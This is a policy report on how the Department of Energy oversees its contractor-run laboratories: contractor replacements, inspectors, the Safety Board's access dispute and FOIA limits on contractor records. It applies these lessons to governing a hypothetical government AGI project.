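Associated Universities, Inc. (AUI), a non-profit founded by nine universities, ran Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island from 1947. In January 1997, tests near a research reactor found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the groundwater. Some later samples had 32 times the level allowed in drinking water. The reactor's used-fuel pool had been leaking six to nine gallons a day, possibly for 12 years, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997).

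The tritium posed little threat to the public, because it would decay below the drinking-water limit before it reached the laboratory's boundary. The neighbours were angry about the delay in finding it. In early 1994 an engineer had proposed monitoring wells near the reactor, at a cost of $15,000 to $30,000. Later that year, staff promised the county they would install the wells, but the laboratory put other safety work first and didn't do so until July 1996.

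GAO also blamed DOE. DOE's site office hadn't followed up on the promise, and several headquarters offices shared responsibility for safety without a clear division of duties. Environment, safety and health together counted for only 7.5 percent of AUI's 1996 evaluation.

On May 1, 1997, seven weeks after taking office, Energy Secretary Federico Peña announced that he was terminating AUI's contract, citing its lax environmental monitoring and the community's loss of trust. Peter Bond, a Brookhaven physicist who became interim director that summer, later described an internal memo in which some senior DOE officials argued that firing a contractor would "wake up" the department's other sites. Bond calls AUI's dismissal the first early termination at a national laboratory. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that DOE had dismissed a weapons plant contractor in 1989, when it removed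 Rockwell International from Rocky Flats, near Denver, after an FBI raid.

DOE fired AUI despite having rated its environmental and safety work good or excellent in 1994 and 1995. Bond writes that DOE first graded operations "excellent" for 1996, then changed the grade to "marginal" two weeks after the firing. GAO instead describes the "excellent" as AUI's own assessment, which DOE overrode.

The dismissed operator, AUI, ran the laboratory for another ten months because DOE had nobody ready to take over. AUI couldn't find a partner and didn't bid. One of the two competing teams withdrew the day before the deadline, so DOE allowed two more weeks. Westinghouse, a member of that team, found a new partner. In November DOE chose Brookhaven Science Associates, a partnership between Battelle and the research foundation of the State University of New York, for a five-year contract worth $2 billion,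 according to AIP's *Developments at Brookhaven National Laboratory* (1997). The partnership took over on March 1, 1998, after a two-month transition that DOE expected to cost about $10 million.

The long wait was hard on the staff. AUI couldn't honour its promises of tenure after it left, and some scientists began looking for other jobs. The interim director, who was also an AUI officer, agreed to step down after scientists complained that he couldn't serve both the company and the laboratory. Bond believes that constant bad publicity and worries about jobs distracted employees and contributed to some of that year's mishaps.

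Much of the urgent cleanup also happened during those ten months. By the end of 1997, workers had shipped out the used fuel and drained the leaking pool, and DOE's inspectors had judged the tritium cleanup effective. The new operator deserves more credit for repairing relations with the neighbours, partly through a community council that questioned managers directly. Bond helped lead the laboratory under AUI and may judge that period generously, but the dates support him. Peña's decision seems to have worked mainly by making everyone pay attention, and they began to do so before the operator changed.

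### Los Alamos since 2005

The University of California ran Los Alamos for six decades without having to compete for the contract. In 2003, after investigators found missing equipment and misuse of purchase cards, DOE announced that it would open the contract to other bidders. The university joined Bechtel and two other companies to form Los Alamos National Security (LANS), which won the contract over a team from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas in December 2005. LANS took over in June 2006, for a much larger fee.

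LANS could have stayed until 2026 if it had earned every extra year available. But it lost two of those years because of the 2014 drum accident, and it didn't earn enough afterwards to keep the contract. NNSA held a new competition, which Triad won in June 2018, and LANS left that autumn after 12 years.

This is the clearest case of DOE using the length of a contract as a penalty. Bechtel and the other companies lost their roles, but the University of California returned as one of Triad's three owners. The university has had a share in every operator since 1943.

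It is harder to say whether the laboratory improved. Triad can earn a smaller fee than LANS could, and it has had successes in weapons work and delays in construction. But the laboratory's budget and workload grew over these years, so that record is weak evidence about the choice of operator.

### Y-12 and Pantex

The competition to run Y-12 and Pantex shows how long it can take to replace an operator. NNSA decided to put both sites under one contract, largely to save money, and began the competition before the 2012 break-in at Y-12. In January 2013 it chose Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), a team led by Bechtel. Losing bidders protested, and CNS didn't take over until July 2014.

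NNSA reopened bidding on the joint contract in November 2020. A year later it chose Nuclear Production One, a partnership between Fluor and a company owned by Amentum, but more protests followed. In May 2022 NNSA cancelled the award and announced separate competitions for the two sites. Its head, Jill Hruby, said each site needed enough management time for its "significantly different work". By then the rivals had learned a good deal about each other's bids, according to Washington Technology's *Back to square one for $28B nuclear management contract* (2022), so a rerun couldn't have put them and any newcomers on an equal footing.

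Pantex finally got a new operator in November 2024. PanTeXas Deterrence, which belongs to BWXT, Fluor, the security company SOC and the Texas A&M University System, could run the site for 20 years. At Y-12, CNS's contract runs until September 30, 2027, almost seven years after NNSA invited bids to replace it. The potential value of CNS's contract has risen from $23.2 billion to $53.8 billion, according to HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts.

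Even under the original plan, CNS would have stayed at Y-12 to finish the Uranium Processing Facility, according to draft NNSA terms reported in Defense Daily's *Outgoing Incumbent To Keep A Little Work At DOE Nuke Weapons Site*. That project is far over budget, but a new builder would have had to learn a complicated, half-finished plant and could have blamed CNS for later problems.

NNSA's ratings can't show whether Pantex has improved, because they barely differ between sites.

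### Extensions and recent competitions

Most decisions about operators get far less attention. In July 2026, DOE signed a new five-year contract with the University of Chicago's company to run Argonne National Laboratory (Bennet 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). The company has run Argonne since 2006, when DOE last held a competition for the contract.

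A month later NNSA used its final one-year option, worth up to $2.3 billion, at the Savannah River Site. Bennet (2026) explains in *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* that the extension keeps the workforce in place while NNSA chooses a long-term operator. In February, NNSA (2026) had asked for bids on a contract that could last just over 20 years and be worth $61.5 billion. The extension is weak evidence of how well the operator performed, because NNSA needed someone to run the site in the meantime.

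DOE completed one laboratory competition in 2026, on its second attempt. In February 2024, it began looking for an operator for the Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia. A year later, the new administration cancelled the search, saying that "key elements" didn't reflect its priorities, and extended the existing contract by 12 months. DOE started again in July 2025 and chose SURATech in March 2026, according to *DOE awards $1.8B contract to LLC to manage Jefferson Lab* (Janney, 2026). SURATech's two owners are Virginia Tech and the university association that already ran the laboratory.

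DOE opened another competition in September, for the contract to manage the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (Jamison, 2026, *DOE Opens Competition for ORISE Management Contract*). NNSA plans to choose Y-12's next operator in 2027.

### Does competition help?

The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) sets out the general argument that competition can bring lower prices, better quality, more innovation and greater public trust. Price matters less at a laboratory because the government reimburses the costs whoever wins, so bidders compete mainly on their managers, plans and record. A competition can still give the agency a choice of directors, and an incumbent that expects a competition has a reason to fix its problems first.

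Six of NNSA's eight operating contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. NNSA warns in *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* that simultaneous competitions make it hard for companies to find enough qualified senior managers and take up much of federal leaders' time. It now aims to hold one competition every other year. Longer contracts, such as the one at Pantex, should help operators keep good managers and finish large projects, though they also postpone the threat of competition.

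The same organisations tend to win. Battelle, the University of California or the University of Chicago has a share in running 11 of DOE's 16 contractor-run laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). Often, part of the old operator returns in the new one:

| Site | Handover | New operator | Owners that were also in the old operator |
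|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven | 1998 | Brookhaven Science Associates | None |
| Los Alamos | 2006 | LANS | University of California |
| Los Alamos | 2018 | Triad | University of California |
| Pantex | 2024 | PanTeXas Deterrence | SOC |
| Fermilab | 2025 | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | University of Chicago and Universities Research Association |
| Jefferson Lab | 2026 | SURATech | Southeastern Universities Research Association |

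There are exceptions, such as Sandia, which passed from Lockheed Martin to Honeywell in 2017. Keeping an old owner can also be sensible, since it knows the site and may have failed at only one part of the job. The University of California's critics, for example, complained far more about its business management than about its physics.

Some scientists fear that frequent competitions favour managers over research. Brookhaven's new director said in 1997 that the old board had been "science oriented" and the new one would be more "management oriented". Bond adds that later laboratory contracts usually paired a scientific institution with organisations experienced in operations. That change was reasonable after a leak had gone unnoticed for a decade. Drawn-out uncertainty is probably the greater danger to long-term science, because it gives the most employable people time to leave.

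None of these cases is a clean test, because the staff, buildings and federal overseers mostly stayed the same. They support a believable threat of replacement more than they support competitions on a fixed timetable. LANS lost a contract it could have kept for eight more years, and other operators would have noticed.

### An operator the agency can't replace

In the hypothetical AGI project, replacing the operator would be much harder than replacing Triad. Only three or four companies can build the most advanced models, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at one of them. One of those companies would already hold the contract. The others might be too busy with their own models, or the agency might reject them over the same conflicts of interest that had caused trouble with the first.

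A laboratory's staff usually stay because few other employers need people who can design warheads or run a particle accelerator. AI researchers have plenty of other offers. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, and jhallard points out that many leading researchers are already rich enough to leave on principle. Researchers sent by the parent company could return to it and keep their shares.

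Departing staff would take much of the project's knowledge with them. The essay stresses tacit knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which odd result in a training run matters, and no contract can transfer that. Its account of a lab falling apart under government pressure is a thought experiment about a hostile takeover of a company, not a change of contractor. But an agency changing contractors would face the same underlying problem, because it could own every file and still not know how to make the next model.

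This dependence may lessen as AI systems do more of the research. The essay suggests that a company run by 15 executives and many automated researchers would be easier for a government to control than one that relied on 200 irreplaceable people. But if a government project's automated researchers were the parent company's commercial models, the company could withdraw them when it left.

The operator would know this. Suppose it expected to earn a fee of $550 million a year for another ten years, or $5.5 billion in total. If it thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the agency would carry out a threat to replace it, its expected loss would be about $275 million, half of one year's fee.

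A handover during a training run would be especially risky. The outgoing operator would have little reason to report a worrying test result, and the incoming one wouldn't yet understand the run well enough to notice one. The agency could pause the run until the new operator was ready, but if the project kept spending $50 billion a year, a two-month pause would cost about $8.3 billion. Officials would be under great pressure to let the old operator finish the run.

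A gap like the one at Brookhaven would be worse in an AGI project. AUI stayed for ten months after its dismissal, but it had nothing to gain by taking the reactor. A dismissed AI company could spend those months with access to weights and methods that would be valuable to its commercial business.

### Making the threat credible

The agency would have to prepare to replace the operator before it needed to. Owning the weights wouldn't be enough, so the contract should also license the government, and any later operator, to use the training code, data and methods for the project, including those that the parent company brought with it. The company would object to handing its secrets to a competitor, so the licence would probably have to ban commercial use and let the agency penalise misuse. Some companies might refuse to bid on those terms, but it would be better for the agency to find that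 out before signing a contract.

The operator could deposit all this material with the agency after every major run, along with records of what had failed. Officials could then test the deposit by having another team train a small model from it. Wherever that team got stuck, the operator would have to write down what was missing.

To keep the researchers, the agency could require the operator to let a successor offer them jobs, and forbid any penalty for accepting. It could also pay part of their compensation as bonuses for staying through a handover, so that less of it depended on the parent company's shares. Nobody could force them to stay, so at a minimum the agency should know which few people the project most depends on, and insist that at least two people understand each critical system.

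The most expensive safeguard would be a standby operator: a second company, or a federal team, that followed the work closely enough to take over. If it took 2 percent of the project's budget, it would cost $1 billion a year, nearly twice the operator's fee. It would also give more people access to the project's secrets. But the standby team could repeat safety tests while it waited. If it had to take over, it could at least keep existing models running and stop a training run safely, even if it couldn't build the next model as well as the first company.

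The contract also needs rules for the handover. Federal employees could hold the keys to the weights, so that on the day a dismissal is announced they could revoke the operator's ability to copy the weights. Any unfinished training run could stop at its latest saved version, and the new operator would test that version before an official decided whether to continue. If the agency couldn't accept the delay, it would have to plan its contract dates around its training runs and keep an operator it no longer trusted until the current run ended.

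## Who inspects a contractor-run site

An agency is unlikely to replace an operator over failures it never hears about. The operator reports on itself, and the field office that supervises it may share the blame for those failures, so several bodies outside this chain of command also inspect DOE's sites. Most of them can demand information, but few can make an operator change anything.

### What each inspector can demand

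| Body | Whom it answers to | What it can demand | What it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE inspector general | The Energy Secretary and Congress, though only the President can remove the inspector general | Records, by subpoena if necessary | Nothing directly, but it refers suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| GAO | Congress | Agency records, with a right to sue for them | Nothing |
| DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments | The Energy Secretary | Access to sites, staff and records | Fines, through enforcement cases |
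| Congressional committees | Voters | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if the majority supports it | New laws and budget cuts, if the rest of Congress agrees |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The President and Congress | Access to defense nuclear facilities, and reports from the Energy Secretary | An answer to its formal recommendations, which the Secretary may reject |

The Department of Energy (DOE) inspector general's office audits spending and investigates fraud. It issued 27 audit and inspection reports and recorded six criminal convictions between October 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). One former contractor employee at the Kansas City weapons-parts plant received 29 months in prison for a kickback scheme that brought in more than $1 million.

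The office has less effect on what DOE pays its contractors. In the same six months, DOE officials ruled on $260.6 million in costs that auditors had questioned, and disallowed none of them. The officials may have had good reason, since a contractor can sometimes justify a cost with better records, and the office recorded no disagreement with management's decisions in that period. But DOE also hadn't yet carried out 233 recommendations it had accepted. The oldest dates from 2007 and concerns contamination at Y-12 with beryllium, a toxic metal.

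GAO works for Congress, so the executive branch can't stop it from publishing an awkward finding about federal overseers. In October, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported GAO's conclusion that staff losses had reduced NNSA's oversight of nuclear material security.

Enterprise Assessments is the only one of these bodies that can itself punish a contractor, but DOE decides who sees its work. In August 2025 the Deputy Energy Secretary requested a 120-day study of the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The office finished its report, but by July 2026 DOE still hadn't given it to the Safety Board.

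Congressional committees have the greatest formal power, but members of the minority party can't issue subpoenas on their own. In October, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026) warned the Energy Secretary that continued evasion would have consequences.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 because of growing concern about how well DOE was protecting workers and the public (Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026). Its resident inspectors at several DOE sites write weekly reports. The Board still finds problems that operators should have prevented. A June fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, was the fourth preventable one at Los Alamos since 2023 (Horwath, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove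 box fire at Los Alamos*, 2026). The Board's staff also described two narrowly avoided accidents in August at the Carlsbad waste repository (ExchangeMonitor, *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says*, 2026).

The Board can't order a repair. After DOE rejected the Board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River, the Board required DOE to report yearly on safety improvements there. DOE missed the April 2026 deadline.

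### The dispute over access

In 2018 DOE issued an order that let the department, rather than the Safety Board, decide what the Board needed to see. The order also let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

Congress overruled DOE in the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2020. The Secretary may now refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need it for their duties. The law also forbids the Board to publish deliberative material, which implies that the Board is entitled to see it. GAO later found that DOE had wrongly tried to take over a decision that belonged to the Board. DOE revised its order, and in 2022 DOE and the Board signed an access agreement that Congress had told them to negotiate.

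DOE and the Board were in dispute again in less than four years. From October 2025, NNSA sites left a growing number of the Board's requests unanswered, and in early 2026 NNSA began withdrawing access that the Board's staff had long had. On March 10, a senior NNSA official and a senior official from DOE's cleanup office sent field offices a memorandum telling them not to share draft safety standards with the Board. If a request seemed to exceed the Board's authority, field offices were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

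The Board has a stronger case than the officials, since Congress had already rejected DOE's position on both drafts and access. The law requires DOE to provide whatever access "the Board considers necessary". The officials do have some legal support, because the Board is an advisory body that covers only defense nuclear facilities, and its functions don't include the safety of nuclear weapons themselves. But as DNFSB (2026) pointed out in an April letter to the Energy Secretary, the sentence after that exclusion entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its work.

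The Board is right, but it still hasn't got the documents. In July DNFSB (2026) told Congress that DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, and called the Board's access problems the most significant in its history. The Board had been unable to finish a review of electrical testers at Pantex, where a stray current near a nuclear explosive could be dangerous. NNSA had also removed information about other kinds of facilities from reports on the Nevada test site, which the Board complained hid details it needed. By then the Energy Secretary still hadn't answered the April letter.

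*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board still lacked full access in Nevada in late November. The Board had also stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE to review them for sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

### Empty seats

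The Safety Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It has lacked a quorum since its chair retired in January 2025, the DNFSB Office of Inspector General (2025) reported. The acting chair left that October, and Patricia Lee has been the only member since, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The law that restored the Board's access in 2020 contributed by also stopping most members from staying on after their terms expire, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* explains.

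The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. That year ended in January 2026. The departing chair had delegated to senior staff the authority to require reports from DOE, but some DOE officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to respond. The Board replies that DOE's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members the Board has. In November the White House still hadn't nominated enough people to fill the seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

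The inspector general's office has no confirmed head either. President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including the Department of Energy's, at the start of his second term (Government Executive, 2026). Sarah Nelson, who had returned to the office in June 2024 as an assistant inspector general, now performs the inspector general's duties (Department of Energy, *Sarah Nelson*).

The office is still working, and it published more reports in the six months to March 2026 than a year earlier. It recorded no interference from DOE. But the number of reports doesn't reveal any investigations the office decided not to open, and a temporary head may find it harder to challenge the administration's main policies.

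A request from Congress may soon test this. In August, under an initiative called Project Velocity, DOE revised 46 of the directives that govern its sites and cancelled four. On November 20, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked Nelson to find out whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording. The signers also feared that DOE would lose its standard reports of incidents and injuries, which help overseers compare sites and notice trouble early.

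Oversight can also lapse during a government shutdown, when contractors may keep operating but many federal employees must stay at home. After the shutdown in fiscal year 2026, Lee (2026) urged DOE and NNSA to keep enough federal safety staff on duty during any future shutdown.

### When a contractor's employee reports a problem

Inspectors often need someone inside to tell them where to look. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board accepts safety complaints from contractors' employees. Such complaints led to a formal investigation at Pantex, where workers had raised concerns about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and repair. The Board sent the Department of Energy 19 possible improvements in October 2025. The department's response was due in April 2026 but hadn't arrived by July.

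The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees but not contractors' staff. Congress gave contractors' employees separate protection in a 2013 pilot programme and made it permanent in 2016. The two systems differ in important ways:

- **Whom an employee may tell.** A federal employee can generally take evidence of wrongdoing to anyone, including a journalist, unless the information is classified or another law forbids its release. The contractor law protects reports only to certain recipients, such as Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, and company managers responsible for dealing with misconduct.
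- **Who handles a complaint of retaliation.** Federal employees can go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. Contractors' employees go to the inspector general of the agency that hired the contractor. The head of that agency then decides whether to order a remedy, such as giving the employee their job back. An employee who gets no remedy can sue.

The Energy Secretary may therefore have to rule against a company that the department relies on. DOE has other procedures for contractors' employees, but it has rarely punished retaliation. GAO found in 2016 that DOE had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years.

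More recent figures are hard to interpret. In the six months to March 2026, the inspector general's office closed 43 whistleblower matters, 42 by letter and one with an investigative report that confirmed retaliation. Many of the 42 complaints may have been weak, but the published figures don't separate weak complaints from those that were hard to prove. DOE still hasn't carried out a 2023 recommendation about its oversight of the programme through which employees raise concerns.

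### A board that can say no

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an oversight system for a government AGI project, including a board modelled partly on the Safety Board. The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership. Unlike the Safety Board, it could forbid large training runs and the use of new models in the project's own research, because Congress would give it legal authority over both.

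The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. They would present one before training a model, before the later training that refines its behavior, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. The board would judge only technical safety, and others would decide strategy and diplomacy.

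In the hypothetical AGI project, such a board would settle who decides on major training runs and on using models for AI research. The rules on inherently governmental functions leave this unclear.

But the board could end up with empty seats too. Suppose it had five seats and needed four votes to approve a run. With one seat empty, any member could block a run, and with two empty, the board could not approve one. The President would then have a strong reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people who would vote yes. If the law instead counted only sitting members, a board reduced to one person, as the Safety Board is now, could approve a run on that person's vote. A fixed minimum number of votes is safer because the project would stop if the board were neglected.

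The board would also depend on the operator, whose staff would write the safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants board members to have the same access to data centers, information and people as the contractors on site, and adds two groups to check the work.

The first is a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, with enough technical staff to look for ways the project's safety methods could fail. DOE's inspector general and GAO probably lack that expertise. A special inspector general could demand the operator's records but would need to know which ones to ask for. A President could also fire this official as easily as an ordinary inspector general.

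The second is a risk monitoring team, which would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. It would have no say in what to do about the risk, so its members would have less reason to skew their estimates towards a decision they favoured. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts disagree enormously about such probabilities. If the operator of a contractor-run project employed the team, the agency would have to rely on yet another of the operator's assessments of itself.

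Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors. The commission's panels have three members, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else present the argument, and can appeal. In an emergency, even a junior employee could have a training run halted immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

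Hastings-Woodhouse warns that existing whistleblower law might not protect these employees. The contractor law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which would be hard to prove for a model that hasn't harmed anyone. One remedy would be to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would also protect some people who raise false alarms, but false alarms would do less harm than silence about a real danger, especially if the panel could dismiss weak cases quickly.

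### Evaluators inside the company

An inspector who covers only the government's data center would not see the parent company's commercial models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Those evaluators could compare the company's commercial and government work and notice, for example, that the company had found a dangerous flaw in its commercial model but hadn't reported it to the project.

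The evaluators would need the company to give them accounts, computing power and explanations of unfamiliar results. The Safety Board's experience suggests that a right to "access" isn't specific enough, so the law could list the meetings, databases and test results that evaluators may see, and let them run their own tests. The draft isn't law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A project could train several generations of models in that time.

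METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has already tried a voluntary form of inspection. It used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, which shows that an outside evaluator with good access can correct what a company reports about itself.

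But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR could still publish its conclusion, though readers can't check that conclusion against the best evidence. A company that grants access voluntarily can also refuse it next time, so an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

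In a government-owned project, the contract could guarantee an outside evaluator access for the whole term and let the operator propose redactions but not make them. The agency might have its own reasons to hide an embarrassing result, so the evaluator should also be able to send the full report, including any classified parts, directly to the congressional committees that fund the project.

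## Records held by the contractor

Inspectors need special rights to see a laboratory's records. Everyone else has to rely on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency wrongly refuses. This right is weaker at a contractor-run laboratory, because the contractor creates most of the records and isn't an agency.

### Why the Act stops at the agency

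FOIA covers executive departments, government corporations and other bodies within the executive branch. Congress left out private organisations that merely receive federal money, and the Supreme Court relied on that choice in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A group of private doctors had spent about $15 million in federal grants on a long study of diabetes treatments, which linked two drugs to heart disease. Federal regulators relied on the published results when they proposed warning labels. Critics of the study wanted the raw data, about 55 million records. The agency that funded the study had the right to inspect the data and take permanent custody of it, but had never used that right.

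The Court held, seven to two, that FOIA covers records an agency has "in fact obtained" but not records it could have obtained. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that "technical niceties" of ownership should not hide the basis of government decisions. He would have considered who paid for a record, who wanted it created and how closely officials supervised the work. By that standard, much of what a national laboratory produces would probably be open to FOIA requests.

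*Forsham* concerned a grant, which supports somebody else's research. An operating contract buys work for the government, so the ruling applies less clearly to a contractor-run laboratory. Under the general test, set by the Supreme Court in *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controlled it when the request arrived. The agency has to prove that a document fails this test.

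To judge control, the federal appeals court in Washington considers four factors:

- whether the document's creator meant to keep control of it
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit
- how far the agency's staff have read it or relied on it
- how far it has become part of the agency's files

A document held outside an agency can still count as an agency record. The same court once ruled that data tapes stored elsewhere qualified because the agency extensively supervised and controlled them, according to the Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor*.

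In 2007 Congress extended the definition of a record to information that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". The Department of Justice reads this narrowly to mean that an agency's files remain agency records when it pays a company to store them, but that a contractor's own documents don't become agency records. This reading is probably right, since the new text covers only information that would already be an agency record if the agency held it. The amendment therefore does little to help someone get a document that a laboratory operator wrote and kept.

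### How DOE divides the records

DOE has dealt with much of this problem by contract. Its standard clause, *Access to and ownership of records* (Department of Energy, 2024), gives the government ownership of every record that the operator acquires or generates in doing the work, with listed exceptions. DOE's FOIA rule (Department of Energy, 2022) lets people request these government-owned records even if only the operator has them. Someone can therefore request a laboratory safety report that no federal official has seen, which might not be possible under *Forsham* alone.

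Five kinds of record belong to the operator:

- employment records, including pay, medical files, ethics cases, employee concerns and inquiries into research misconduct
- confidential company finances, internal governance records and correspondence with corporate headquarters
- records of the operator's own purchasing, except cost and accounting records
- legal opinions, litigation files and other privileged documents
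- technology-transfer records, such as licences and the correspondence about them, protected information from joint research, and patent files where the operator keeps the rights

DOE officials can still inspect, copy and audit all of these records. When a contract ends, DOE can also demand copies of the operator's records, and it owns the copies it receives. But DOE's right to inspect records doesn't give the public access to them. In a case described by the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2016), a requester argued that because NNSA could inspect the Los Alamos operator's records, it should obtain the documents and release them. The Supreme Court had rejected much the same argument in *Forsham*.

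Some government-owned records are also hard to get. If the operator certifies that releasing technical data would cause competitive harm, or claims a legal privilege, DOE will release the record only if the government has a copy. An agency can therefore keep such a record from the public by never asking the operator for it. DOE says it will apply this policy so as to maximise disclosure about the environment, health, safety and employee grievances. Requesters can cite that statement, but it gives them no firm right to the records.

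DOE can change which records the contractor owns by rewriting its own regulation. In late 2024 it deleted four of the five categories of contractor-owned records by mistake. When it restored them in July 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) explained that without them the number of contractor-owned records would shrink significantly. It didn't invite public comment, because the public had already had a chance to comment on earlier versions of the text.

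DOE also has operators publish finished research without waiting for a request. The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), an order approved in August, requires DOE to make technical reports, papers, data and software public as soon as practicable unless a restriction applies. It excludes drafts, preliminary analyses, plans for future research and messages between colleagues, which are often the documents that would show, after an accident, who knew what beforehand.

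### A request for some title pages

In August 2025 John Vistica asked DOE's Idaho office for design documents from industry teams that had designed nuclear reactors for NASA that could power a base on the Moon. Battelle Energy Alliance, which operates Idaho National Laboratory, had run the purchase. Vistica wanted each team's document with the main text blacked out, which would have left only title pages, headers, footers, document numbers and creation dates.

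The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of John Vistica* (2026) sets out what followed:

- **August 19, 2025:** Vistica files the request.
- **September 22, 2025:** The Idaho office refuses, because the operator owns the records.
- **December 19, 2025:** After Vistica appeals, the Idaho office withdraws its letter, and the appeals office dismisses the case as moot.
- **April 6, 2026:** The Idaho office refuses again, in a revised letter.
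- **July 6, 2026:** The appeals office receives a second appeal.
- **July 20, 2026:** It denies the appeal, 11 months after the request.

The appeals office started with the contract, under which purchasing records belong to the operator and cost records belong to the government. It treated the designs as purchasing records because the teams had submitted them in response to Battelle Energy Alliance's request for proposals.

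All four control factors also went against Vistica. The operator had declined to give up control. DOE could inspect and copy the documents but not dispose of them. There was no evidence that anyone in the Idaho office had read them, and a search of the office's files did not find them. Vistica argued that the records belonged to NASA, but the appeals office replied that DOE can't decide FOIA questions for another agency. Vistica could still sue, or ask NASA, which had acknowledged receiving the completed studies.

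The decision follows the contract, but it stretches the term "purchasing record" from the paperwork of a purchase to the thing purchased. An AGI operator that hired another company to test a model could use the same reasoning to claim that the test report was a purchasing record and therefore belonged to the operator.

The contract also outweighed strong evidence of federal control in the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of DLA Piper, LLP* (2022). The law firm wanted correspondence about a technology licence that Battelle had granted at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In December 2021, the appeals office sent the case back because local officials hadn't applied the tests for an agency record. It later found that any emails were on DOE's servers, so DOE could be said to have obtained them, and that two of the four control factors favoured the firm. The firm still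 lost because the contract gave licence correspondence to Battelle.

Requesters sometimes win. In July 2022, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals granted an appeal in *In the Matter of Los Alamos Study Group* after NNSA had said that documents its contractor had found weren't agency records.

### What an agency may still withhold

An agency can refuse to release even its own records if one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers information that officials have properly classified. Another covers information that a different law keeps secret, such as nuclear weapons data under the Atomic Energy Act.

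A third exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store took in food-stamp payments. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential. An AI company would have little trouble meeting the first condition, since it already keeps most of its training methods private.

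Delay can also defeat a request. In July 2026, Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued for a study on making plutonium pits, saying the government had unlawfully failed to hand it over, according to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Nuclear Watch New Mexico sues Department of Energy for plutonium pit report* (2026). In August, a federal court struck down a DOE policy that could have let the department close thousands of pending requests, American Oversight (2026) reported. The system seems to work better for historical records. Los Alamos National Laboratory works on more than a hundred requests a year, and Manhattan Project documents are among the most common subjects.

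### Fermilab's clause on AI data

Clause H.46 (July 2026) of Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) gives some AI research extra protection from disclosure. It applies only to work under one Genesis Mission funding call. Projects that include open research get terms that encourage publication. In other projects, participants may mark two kinds of data as protected: "Curated Data", generated under the project's second milestone or technical objective, and "Model Data", generated under the third milestone, the creation of an AI model.

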